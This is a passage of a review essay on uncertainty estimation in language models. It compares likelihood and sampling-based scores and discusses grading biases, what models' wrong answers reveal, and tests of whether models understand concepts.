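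The paper reports that steered sampling detects wrong answers better than ordinary sampling on several sets of questions. Steering finds alternative answers that ten random samples might miss, but it also makes them look more common than they are. To correct for this, the method weights each answer by how much more or less often the unsteered model would produce it than the steered one. Without the weights, a model that produces "Sydney" once in a thousand attempts would look as uncertain as one that produces it every third time.

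### The case for simple likelihood

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that sampling is often unnecessary. Their score, G-NLL, is the negative log probability of the greedy answer:

G-NLL = − Σ ln(probability of the most likely token at each step)

For "The capital is Canberra" in the invented example, the steps have probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the score is 0.92 + 0.51 + 0.36, or about 1.78. A higher score means less confidence.

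Their theoretical argument starts from the penalty for a wrong prediction. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, the model's expected penalty, by its own probabilities, is its entropy, which requires the probabilities of all possible answers to compute. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected penalty is one minus the probability of the most probable answer, so nothing about the other answers matters. The second penalty seems more natural for someone who only wants to know whether to accept the top answer.

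The practical argument for top-answer confidence is that a few samples give a poor estimate of entropy. In simulations with a tiny vocabulary, where the true values could be calculated, the probability of the greedy answer was usually close to that of the best answer, but estimates of entropy from several samples varied widely. Aichberger and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. The bound grows with the square of the largest correction weight, which could be a problem for methods that steer generation.

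The tests covered six models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on questions from trivia, school arithmetic and Google searches. G-NLL had an average AUROC of .721. The best of five entropy scores, each based on ten samples, was the version of semantic entropy that only counts answers, with an average of .707. G-NLL was ahead in 13 of 18 comparisons and used about a tenth of the computation.

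These results agree with Fadeeva and colleagues' finding that semantic entropy is no better than probability. They are weaker evidence about dissimilarity, which Aichberger and colleagues did not include. Aichberger and colleagues also left for later work the probability of the most probable meaning, which would apply their argument to meanings instead of strings. That score requires several samples, so it would lose the advantage of needing less computation, but it may well be the fairest measure of top-answer confidence to compare with agreement.

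### Grading errors and answer length

The lead of .014 is also small compared with the effect of changing the grading method. For short answers, Aichberger and colleagues graded the same replies twice, once by word overlap with the reference answer and once with a language model as judge. Averaged over the six models, G-NLL's lead over the best entropy score was about .013 with word overlap and .005 with the judge.

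Answer length is a probable reason. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that if a grader's errors are unrelated to a method's score, the errors add noise to the results but favour no method. If the errors and the score both depend on something else, such as answer length, the AUROC becomes systematically wrong.

Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the grader requires a word-overlap score of at least 0.5. The reply "Canberra" scores 1. The reply "The capital is Canberra" scores 0.4 because only one of its four words matches, so the grader marks it wrong. The longer reply is also less probable (0.168 compared with 0.35), so low probability appears to predict an error even though the reply is correct.

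Santilli and colleagues found this effect with four models and four question sets. Answer length alone was a competitive predictor of correctness when they graded by word overlap, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading. They also had people mark 450 answers, and language models agreed with those marks more closely than the other graders did. Scores from AlignScore, the trained grader that Fadeeva and colleagues used, did not depend on answer length, so length bias is less likely to explain the results Fadeeva and colleagues reported.

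Judges have problems of their own. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, calculate that if a grader flips each mark at random with probability p, an AUROC of A becomes

A(1 − 2p) + p

Flipping 10% of the marks lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. In a finite test, the flipped marks can also favour one method over another by chance. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, larger than many of the differences that papers report. Averaging over four judges roughly halved this standard deviation.

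They also show how much a researcher could improve a method's results by choosing a favourable grader. G-NLL was among the three best methods in 38% of the tests when marks were averaged over several judges, and in 69% when the most favourable grader was used. For semantic entropy with a correction for length, the figures were 56% and 67%. The averaged results therefore favour that version of semantic entropy over G-NLL, even though the team included all three people who proposed G-NLL. Across a wider range of tasks, they found no method that was best overall, although simple scores were often competitive and G-NLL did well on code.

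These comparisons suggest that measuring how far a model's other answers support its top one is useful for short replies, particularly when combined with the top answer's probability. They don't support the claim that the spread of answers is generally a better guide to correctness than that probability.

### Small models with confident tokens

For some models, token probabilities may give no indication of whether an answer is right. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and question set, the average entropy of the next token was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers, which means that nearly all the probability was typically on one token.

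On one question about how a passage continues, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered D with a token entropy of zero. But five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy was 1.92 bits, so Mudgal's system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

It is hard to see how both measurements could describe the same choice. If the model gave D a probability above 0.999, as Mudgal reports for tokens in these answers, the chance that three of five samples give other letters is about one in a hundred million. The entropy figures may come from a different stage of the process, or the samples may have included reasoning that led to different letters. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that token probabilities fail in small models.

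The practical results were also mixed. Sending uncertain questions to a larger model gave the highest accuracy in 13 of the 35 combinations, more than any other method in the study, and in two cases raised accuracy by 50 percentage points. But each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and much of the gain came from the quality of the larger model. The small model SmolLM2, for example, improved by an average of 26 points with one larger model and 3 with another. Gemma 3 1B gave nearly the same answer every time even when it was wrong, so its samples rarely indicated uncertainty.

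### Withholding part of the context

Most tests check whether a score is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Another test is to take away information the model needs and see whether its answers vary more. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, did this with 400 passages and a question about each. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each question with the whole passage, with the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or with no passage, and sampled ten short answers each time.

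The entropy of the answers rose steadily and accuracy fell as the passage got shorter. Entropy was about 80% lower with the full passage than without it. The share of samples that gave the most common answer changed more slowly. On 148 questions that clearly depended on the passage, accuracy without it was 5%, but an average of 52% of samples still gave the most common answer.

Van Buuren calls this share "confidence", but it is a measure of agreement, so his experiment compares two summaries of the same samples. He did not use token probabilities or ask the model how sure it was. The contrast in the 148 questions is also partly a result of his selection, because he chose questions that had high entropy without the passage. A share of 52% with 5% accuracy is poor calibration, but entropy can't be miscalibrated in this way because it isn't a probability.

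The results for all 400 questions are more useful. When the model had half of the passage, entropy accounted for 24% of the variation in accuracy between questions, and the share of the most common answer accounted for 19%. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the way the remaining answers divide matters, which theory leaves open. Suppose six of ten samples agree. The share is 60% however the other four divide, but the entropy is 0.67 nats if they all give one rival answer and 1.23 if they give four different answers. Since entropy predicted accuracy better, scattered alternatives were probably a worse sign than a single strong rival.

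Entropy does not measure whether a model's alternative answers are the right kind of thing. When the model was asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50 without the passage, its answers included "Celebration of greatness", "Legacy Game" and "Broncos vs. Panthers". The first two are wrong but could be themes, while the third is a pair of teams. Critics noticed the same sort of category error in Watson.

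In about 10% of cases, the model consistently gave one wrong answer when it had no passage. For example, when asked what AFC stands for, it replied "Asian Football Confederation", but the missing passage was about American football. Without the passage, that is a good answer. The low entropy correctly reflects how consistently the model would give it, but doesn't show that the question was ambiguous. A person who knew both meanings might have pointed out the ambiguity.

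### Reasoning models

A model's possible answers can change as it writes out its reasoning. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) examined whether these answers converge on the right one. They had the model continue many times from several points in its reasoning and recorded the final answers. This gave them the entropy of the answers and the probability of the correct answer at each point.

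They then computed the correlation between the entropy and the negative log probability of the correct answer. A value near 1 means the correct answer becomes more probable as the answers converge, and a negative value means it tends to become less probable. The table shows results for four of the sixteen models on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and harder algebra problems from mathematics competitions (MATH).

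| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | −.32 | −.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction training | .76 | .49 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction training | .87 | .73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B | Reasoning training | .80 | −.77 |

For most base models, growing agreement was a poor indicator of progress towards the right answer, and instruction training generally made it a better one. This is compatible with evidence that such training damages calibration, because calibration concerns how large the probabilities are, whereas this correlation concerns whether they move together in the right direction. A badly overconfident model could still become more confident mostly when it is moving towards the right answer.

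Whether agreement between answers indicates correctness can depend on a problem's difficulty, as results from the distilled DeepSeek model show. This is a small model trained on the reasoning of a much larger one. Its answers usually converged on the correct one in school arithmetic, but tended to converge on a wrong one in competition algebra. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute such reversals to problems beyond a model's ability, and larger instruction-trained models kept a strong positive correlation between convergence and correctness on the same problems. The study did not compare entropy with a measure of top-answer confidence, so it can't show which is the better guide for reasoning models. But it does mean that stopping a model's reasoning once its answers agree could, on hard enough problems, lock in a wrong answer.

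## What a model's wrong answers reveal

A model that alternates between "Paris" and "Lyon" gets the same semantic entropy score as one that alternates between "Paris" and "banana". We have to look at each model's wrong answers to tell them apart.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean explained in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) why a model's preferences among wrong answers matter. A network that recognises pictures may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. The ratio reflects something the network has learned about how cars, trucks and carrots look, and recording only its top answers would lose that information.

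In "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a smaller network to match a larger one's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. They raised the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, so that the small ones would affect the training. If the larger network's probabilities for car, truck and carrot are in the ratio 1 to 0.001 to 0.000001, a temperature of 5 turns them into 76%, 19% and 5%. In one test with handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the larger network's probabilities had shown how much the other digits looked like a 3.

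The smaller network learned which classes resemble one another. That is real knowledge, but a network can learn that trucks look like cars without learning what either is for.

### Measuring 189 models by their choice of distractor

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, looked for similar information in multiple-choice tests. They fitted Bock's nominal response model to 189 language models instead of human test takers. The models ranged from 70 million parameters to recent systems such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and the 31,554 questions came from 14 benchmarks. For every question, they recorded the probability each model gave to each option letter at the first token, with no written reasoning.

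To Bock's score for option k, aₖθ + cₖ, in which aₖ reflects how the option's appeal changes with ability θ, Fei and colleagues added three things that vary between language models:

score of option k = (1 − g) × s(aₖθ + cₖ + dₖ) + g × rₖ

The sharpness s describes how concentrated a model's probabilities are, since two models can rank the options identically while one gives its top option 97% and the other 50%. The term dₖ is a model's bias towards a position, such as option A, regardless of the option's content. The term g, which represents guessing, rises from 0 towards 1 as a question gets harder relative to the model's ability. The model's choice then depends less on the content of the options and more on its guessing tendencies, rₖ. The scores are converted to probabilities as in Bock's model.

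The researchers tested their method by hiding a fifth of the model-and-question pairs at a time, fitting the method to the rest and predicting the hidden responses. They also compared the estimated abilities of 48 models with their positions on Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies.

| Method | Right or wrong predicted correctly | Chosen option predicted correctly | Rank correlation with Arena |
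|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that uses only right or wrong | 82.3% | 64.3% | 0.885 |
| Bock's model, fitted to chosen options | 81.5% | 67.0% | 0.831 |
| Full model of Fei and colleagues | 84.0% | 70.7% | 0.920 |

The full model did best on all three. Bock's model, in the middle row, also uses the wrong answers, but it predicted correctness slightly worse than the right-or-wrong method did. Its ability estimates also matched the Arena ranking less well than plain accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.866. The wrong answers seem to help only when the method also allows for sharpness, position and guessing. The right-or-wrong methods made no such allowances for each model, so some of the full model's gain probably comes from these allowances rather than from the wrong answers.

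A second analysis isolates what the choice of distractor adds. Fisher information measures how precisely a response locates a test taker's ability. For Bock's model it splits into the part from being right or wrong and a part from the choice of wrong option:

added information = (1 − P) × variance of a among the wrong options

where P is the chance of a right answer and the variance weights each wrong option by its share of the errors. If all distractors have the same a, the choice between them adds nothing. In the earlier example with Canberra, Sydney and Toronto, the choice of wrong city adds 124% to the information at an ability of −1, 39% at 0 and only 12% at 1, mainly because able test takers rarely choose Toronto.

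Fei and colleagues found an average gain of 101% across the 14 benchmarks, with a gain on every one. They also estimated the abilities of new models from their wrong answers alone. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the data, compared with 0.979 for an estimate based only on which answers were right. The 0.943 correlation is impressive, but part of it may arise because a list of a model's errors also shows which questions it failed. With the full method, 41 well-chosen questions were enough to rank new models much as the whole collection did (a Kendall correlation of 0.85).

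This is good evidence that models' wrong answers are far from random, and that stronger and weaker models tend to choose different ones. It is weaker evidence about what they understand. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they describe each model's ability with a single number, θ, so a model that is good at law and bad at chemistry can have the same θ as one with the opposite strengths. In a science question whose answer is the Sun, they treat "Saturn" as a distractor that reflects partial knowledge. But a distractor's value shows only that models of a certain ability tend to choose it. Stronger models may prefer "Saturn" because they know more about the solar system, or because they have learned from more text in which the question's words appear near "Saturn".

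The study also measures models rather than individual answers. Its results can't be used to judge whether a particular runner-up should raise or lower someone's trust in the top answer, or in the same model's answer to the next question on the subject.

### Do models make the mistakes students make?

Human errors are another standard for judging distractors. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option questions with data on how many students had chosen each option. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they checked whether it had picked the students' most common wrong answer. They tested this first by showing the model all the options and having it choose a letter, and also by computing the probability of each option's text separately, given only the question, and averaging it over the tokens.

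| Model | Questions right, choosing a letter | Errors matching students' favourite, choosing a letter | Errors matching students' favourite, options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 44% | 51.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 8B | 61% | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 70B | 77% | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 86% | 59.3% | 42.6% |

A model that picked among the three distractors at random would choose the students' favourite a third of the time, so all these figures are above chance. In an example from the paper, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three distractors, so the favourite receives 30 of every 65 wrong answers, or 46%. If that is typical, models that err pick the favourite about as often as individual students who err.

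Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models about a thousand questions in reading, American history and economics, and compared the probability each model gave each option with the share of students who chose it. They averaged over four orderings of the options to remove the effect of position, and adjusted each model's temperature to match the students' choices as closely as possible. Their baseline gave the right answer the same higher probability on every question and split the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this baseline, and only on one set of reading questions for learners of English.

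The two studies sound contradictory, but they measured different things. Liu and colleagues looked only at errors and only at the first choice. Säuberli and colleagues compared whole distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one form of which is

divergence = Σ (student share) × ln(student share / model probability)

summed over the options. This is 0 for a perfect match. Imagine that 60% of students answer a question correctly and 20%, 12% and 8% choose the three distractors. The baseline, with 60% on the right answer and 13.3% on each distractor, has a divergence of 0.03. A model with 60% on the right answer and 36%, 3% and 1% on the distractors has ranked them exactly as students do, but its divergence is 0.22. It would look excellent by the first study's measure and worse than the baseline by the second's.

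Models can favor the distractors that students often choose without matching how often students choose each one. Liu and colleagues' other results fit this reading. For the five models in their main comparison, the correlations between the models' probabilities for distractors and the students' choices were only 0.28 to 0.37 when the models chose letters, and 0.13 to 0.18 when the models scored each option separately.

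*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) reports that the models it tested had moderate success at predicting which wrong answer students choose most often, but did much worse at predicting which one they rarely choose. Recognising a tempting error seems easier for these models than recognising a silly one, as people do when they laugh at Watson's list.

### Understanding or shared text

A human-like error could mean that a model has some of the knowledge a student has. It could also mean that the model was trained on a lot of text by people who make that error, or on text in which the wrong answer often appears near the words of the question.

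Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, accuracy nearly doubled, from 44% to 86%, while the match between the models' errors and students' errors rose by only about eight percentage points. If such errors were a sign of understanding, we might expect a much larger rise. Even the small rise is hard to interpret, because the small model made 1,781 errors and the large one 435, so the two figures come from different sets of questions. The questions a large model still gets wrong may simply be those with one especially tempting distractor.

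Another result in the same study counts against the simplest version of the shared-text explanation. If models matched students merely because the popular wrong answer is likely to follow the question in ordinary text, the match should be clearest when each option is scored alone, but it was weaker than when the options were shown together. Seeing them together seems to help a model find the tempting one, perhaps because it can then rule out the others. This is only mild evidence of partial knowledge, because the probability of a text also depends on its wording, which adds noise when options are scored alone.

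Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a four-option question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Agreement is higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. On questions about Colombian law, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

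Both explanations predict this pattern, so agreement on errors doesn't distinguish between them. Models trained on much the same text should learn the same misconceptions, and models that can rule out the two silly options will all be left with the same plausible wrong answer.

New questions are a better test because neither they nor students' typical wrong answers to them can be in the training text. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used a 21-question physics test on relative motion that had not appeared online. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each question 30 times and compared the answers with those of 267 students. In 20 cases, a model got a question wrong at least once. The model's most common wrong answer matched the students' in only seven of those cases, which is close to chance.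 The models also tended to repeat one wrong option, while students' errors were more varied.

The models mostly misread the drawings rather than misunderstanding the physics, so these figures give little support to the shared-text explanation. One question showed a drone flying straight across a river while a boat passed along it, and asked how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. About 84% of students correctly said that it moves faster than when seen from the bank. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. In the written working that the prompt required, it described the drone as flying partly along the river and applied the correct physics to that scene. The main test left the model's built-in reasoning mode off, but switching it on barely helped.

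On another question, Gemini 3 Flash described the picture wrongly in 23 of 30 attempts but still gave the right answer every time, because its mistake affected only one of the wrong options. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when its physics is sound, or correctly after misreading the picture. In both of these cases, the model gave the same answer on every attempt.

Imitating weak students is also a different skill from knowing the subject. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play classrooms of pupils with different levels of skill, and used the results to predict how hard real pupils would find 631 mathematics questions. Gemma models, which were relatively weak at mathematics, made better predictions than stronger Qwen and Llama models. For the oldest pupils, the predictions from a Gemma model that could answer 72% of the questions had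 a correlation of 0.74 with real success rates, compared with 0.51 for a Qwen model that could answer 93%. Being weaker at mathematics was not enough on its own, since the correlation was only 0.44 for a Llama model that could answer 81%.

Student-like errors are poor evidence of understanding. The wrong answer most students choose is usually plausible, but an answer can be plausible without being popular. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that the distractors (wrong options) models write resemble one another but generally not the ones people write. Some of the models' distractors may still be sensible, but judging that requires a measure of plausibility that doesn't depend on what students choose.

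### Scoring plausibility directly

*Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) introduces PlausibleQA, a collection of 10,000 factual questions with ten wrong answers each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the wrong answers and scored the plausibility of each from 0 to 100. It then compared the answers to each question in pairs, which produced finer scores. In one of the paper's examples, New York is a much more plausible capital of the United States than Memphis.

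Six people checked a sample of 500 pairs, with three people judging each pair. The majority agreed with the model's choice of the more plausible answer 79% of the time (87% for easy cases and 69% for hard ones). People who know the right answer can therefore agree reasonably well with a model about which wrong answers are sensible, though less well when the difference is subtle.

The scores predicted how easily wrong answers mislead models. Eight models did worse on multiple-choice questions when the distractors were the three most plausible candidates than when they were the three least plausible. In a second test, five models judged whether each wrong answer was correct, on questions they could answer themselves, and they accepted the more plausible ones more often. The smallest of the five rejected wrong answers most often, 46% of the time, compared with 34% for a model more than twenty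 times its size. A general tendency to reject answers may explain this result, because the test included no right answers and a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

In 2026 three members of the team used plausibility to predict how hard a question is for language models. The method in Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, has a model write up to 20 wrong answers and score their plausibility. It lowers the scores of famous answers, using views of their Wikipedia pages, and rescales all the scores to add up to 1. The difficulty is then

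difficulty = entropy of the rescaled scores / log₂(number of answers)

The difficulty score is based on the idea that a question is hard when many wrong answers are about equally convincing. Four wrong answers with scores of 90, 10, 10 and 10 give a difficulty of 0.60, and four with equal scores give 1.

The team tested this with ten models on four sets of questions. They grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly, then correlated that number with each group's average estimated difficulty. A correlation of −1 would mean the estimated difficulty fell steadily as more models succeeded. They also tried a simpler score, the average plausibility of the wrong answers.

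| Question set | Average plausibility | Entropy of plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 0.03 | −0.90 |
| QASC (school science) | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | −0.25 | −0.96 |
| TriviaQA | −0.51 | −0.88 |

Entropy predicted failure much better, which counts against the idea that the plausibility of the alternatives is what matters. The rescaling removes the overall level of plausibility, so four wrong answers that each score 5 out of 100 give a difficulty of 1, the same as four that each score 80. How evenly plausibility was spread among the wrong answers predicted failure, much as scattered answers were a worse sign than a single strong rival in van Buuren's experiment.

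The high correlations also describe averages over at most eleven groups, so they overstate how well the method predicts a single question. The team searched for the best number of wrong answers and the best strength for the fame adjustment, an advantage the rival methods did not have. The result still held reasonably well without the adjustment, and when the model that wrote the wrong answers did not have the right one.

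The more serious limit for testing understanding is that one model wrote the wrong answers, and each question had the same difficulty score for all ten answering models. The method can show that a question is hard, but not that one model understands it better than another. The methods it was compared with included a model's difficulty ratings, readability formulas and a model's loss on the correct answer, but not the answering model's confidence in its top answer.

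### Choosing the wrong answer on purpose

Asking a model to pick a bad alternative is a more direct test of whether it can recognise one. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, reduced questions about science and common sense to two options, one right and one wrong. They asked models to choose the right option and, separately, to choose the wrong one. Knowing which option is right also tells you which is wrong, so a consistent model should do equally well at both tasks.

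GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon were all worse at choosing the wrong option than the right one on every set of questions. When GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning on science questions from ARC, its choices of right and wrong options were consistent 85.5% of the time, although it repeated its direct answer 97% of the time when asked again. For the largest Falcon model on questions about social situations, the figures were 69% and 91%. Random variation between samples therefore can't explain the mismatch.

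But much of the failure probably came from confusion about the task. When asked for the wrong option, some smaller models chose it less than half the time, which is below chance and suggests that they were still looking for the right one. Balepur and colleagues read a sample of failed explanations and found that many were arguments that the chosen option was correct. The gap was also smaller for larger models, and all of these models are now very old.

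Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The closest later evidence comes from questions with a "none of the above" option. Mozafari and colleagues found that models did worse when "None of them" was the right choice and tended to pick a wrong answer instead. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that worked out a correct result, failed to find it among the options, and recalculated until they matched one of the listed numbers. A model that does this assumes that one option must be right, so its probabilities for the options are weak evidence of whether it finds any of them sensible.

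### Questions with several right answers

Some alternative answers are correct. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave models number sequences that more than one rule could produce. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if each number is 4 more than the last, but with 15 under a less obvious rule that works on the numbers' binary digits. The models received a list of the permitted types of rule in advance.

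Bartsch and colleagues then asked whether a model "held" the other valid answer, meaning that it gave that answer a higher probability than any invalid one. They could run this test only on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, because the other models' token probabilities were not available. The model almost always passed when asked for the next number, but it passed at most 30% of the time when asked to choose the rule behind the sequence. This suggests that a model can rank sensible alternatives above the rest without much grasp of why they are sensible.

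The test concerns how answers rank, so their probabilities could be tiny. The paper gives a median log probability of about −13.8 for valid answers that the model did not choose and −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about one in a million and one in a billion. Such round figures may be default values for answers that were not among the five the model's interface returned. If they are real measurements, no realistic number of samples would have uncovered most of the valid alternatives.

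The results were better, but still poor, when Bartsch and colleagues directly asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 to list every valid answer. Most of the answers the models listed were valid, but even the best result covered only 41% of the valid continuations and 49% of the valid rules. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised these figures, so the models may have held more answers than they listed.

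Ambiguity also changes what it means when a model's answers disagree. A model that answers 19 half the time and 15 half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as one that splits evenly between Canberra and Sydney when asked for Australia's capital, so only the content of the answers distinguishes the two cases. Both 19 and 15 are defensible, and a person who understood the problem would mention both.

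### A comparison still to be made

The studies above show that wrong answers carry information about a model's general ability, and that plausible wrong answers mislead models more than silly ones. None of them tests whether a model with sensible second choices understands the subject better than an equally confident model with absurd ones, which is the idea that led critics to laugh at Watson's list. No published study seems to compare how well the plausibility of a model's alternatives and its confidence in its top answer predict its performance on related questions.

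Such an experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would pick several hundred facts or concepts and write one main question and perhaps ten related ones for each. If the main question asked for Australia's capital, one of the others could ask where its parliament meets. The related questions should need the same knowledge without being rewordings of the first. A range of models would answer the main question many times, and people who didn't know which model had produced an answer would rate how sensible each alternative was, from 0 to 1. The plausibility of a model's alternatives would then be

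plausibility = Σ pᵢrᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of alternative i and rᵢ is its rating, summed over the answers that differ in meaning from the top one. Take the two models that each answered "Canberra" in six of ten samples. If Sydney and Melbourne have ratings of 0.9 and 0.7 and appear equally often, the first model scores 0.8. If Toronto and "kangaroo" have ratings of 0.1 and 0, the second scores 0.05. Agreement is 0.6 for both.

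The researcher would then predict the share of related questions each model gets right, first from its confidence and agreement, then with plausibility added. The researcher would check these predictions on concepts and models not used to fit them. Confidence should mean the total probability of all wordings that share the top answer's meaning, because the probability of one wording would be too weak a baseline.

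Some questions have more sensible wrong answers than others, so the fair way to test models is to compare them on the same question. The analysis should include cases in which the top answer was right, because association and understanding are hardest to tell apart there. It should also allow for how often each alternative appears in text near the words of the question. Otherwise a model would get credit for offering "Sydney" just because it is a famous Australian city. A very confident model may produce no alternatives in a hundred samples. The researcher could then use beam candidates or ask the model for its second choice, but would have to report those cases separately.

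If plausibility still improved the predictions after all this, it would be the first good evidence that second choices reveal understanding that confidence doesn't measure. If it didn't, we could learn little about a model's understanding from its absurd answers. A rough version of the test might not need new answers from the models, because Fei and colleagues have already recorded the option probabilities of 189 models on more than 31,000 questions. Someone would still need to find groups of those questions that depend on the same concept, and have people rate how plausible the distractors are.

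## Consistency across related questions

A model that had memorised the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and nothing else about the country could answer "Canberra" in all of a hundred samples. Repeating a question measures how firmly a model connects it with one answer, but doesn't show whether the model understands the fact, in the sense of being able to use it elsewhere. Asking related questions tests that ability more directly.

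*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple example, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact stated in one direction often can't use it in the other. For example, it may correctly name a famous person's mother but be unable to say who that woman's famous child is. Resampling the first question would not reveal this failure.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers usually ask only a few questions about each concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a few are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the rule is 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

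They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule f that labels each relevant piece of text valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct rule. A keystone set S is a smallest set of test items for which the following holds:

if f is a rule that a person might hold, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The guarantee covers only rules that people might hold. A model could get every item in S right and still have the wrong rule if it misreads concepts in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of a model if it can misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, though it would be enough for the model's misunderstandings to be among the human ones. In the comparisons of distractors, models' wrong answers only partly matched students', so this condition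 probably fails.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were asked to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and they got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to say whether given examples were genuine, write an example that met extra constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, completed a poem with words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

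| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Range across models | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Editing a text | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate in the first row so that 1 means chance performance, since someone who guessed would classify half of the examples correctly. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger and makes them harder to interpret. That is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two columns, which the paper had not doubled.

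Its stronger objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any humans, though they describe the models' combinations of right and wrong answers as irreconcilable with any answer a human would give. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and some people can write a haiku but can't define one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar worry by showing selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Each example is persuasive, but the examples don't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

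Some of the tasks were also hard for reasons other than the concept being tested. A model might have to write a literary example about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or build a game whose payoffs matched given numbers. Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory writing task but got most of the psychological bias ones right, which suggests that the constraints mattered. The examples for the bias questions were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists labelled the posts by majority vote, and a reader could reasonably dispute some of the labels.

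A single correct definition is weak evidence that anyone understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried also requiring several correct classifications before giving a model credit, and found only modest gains. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time.

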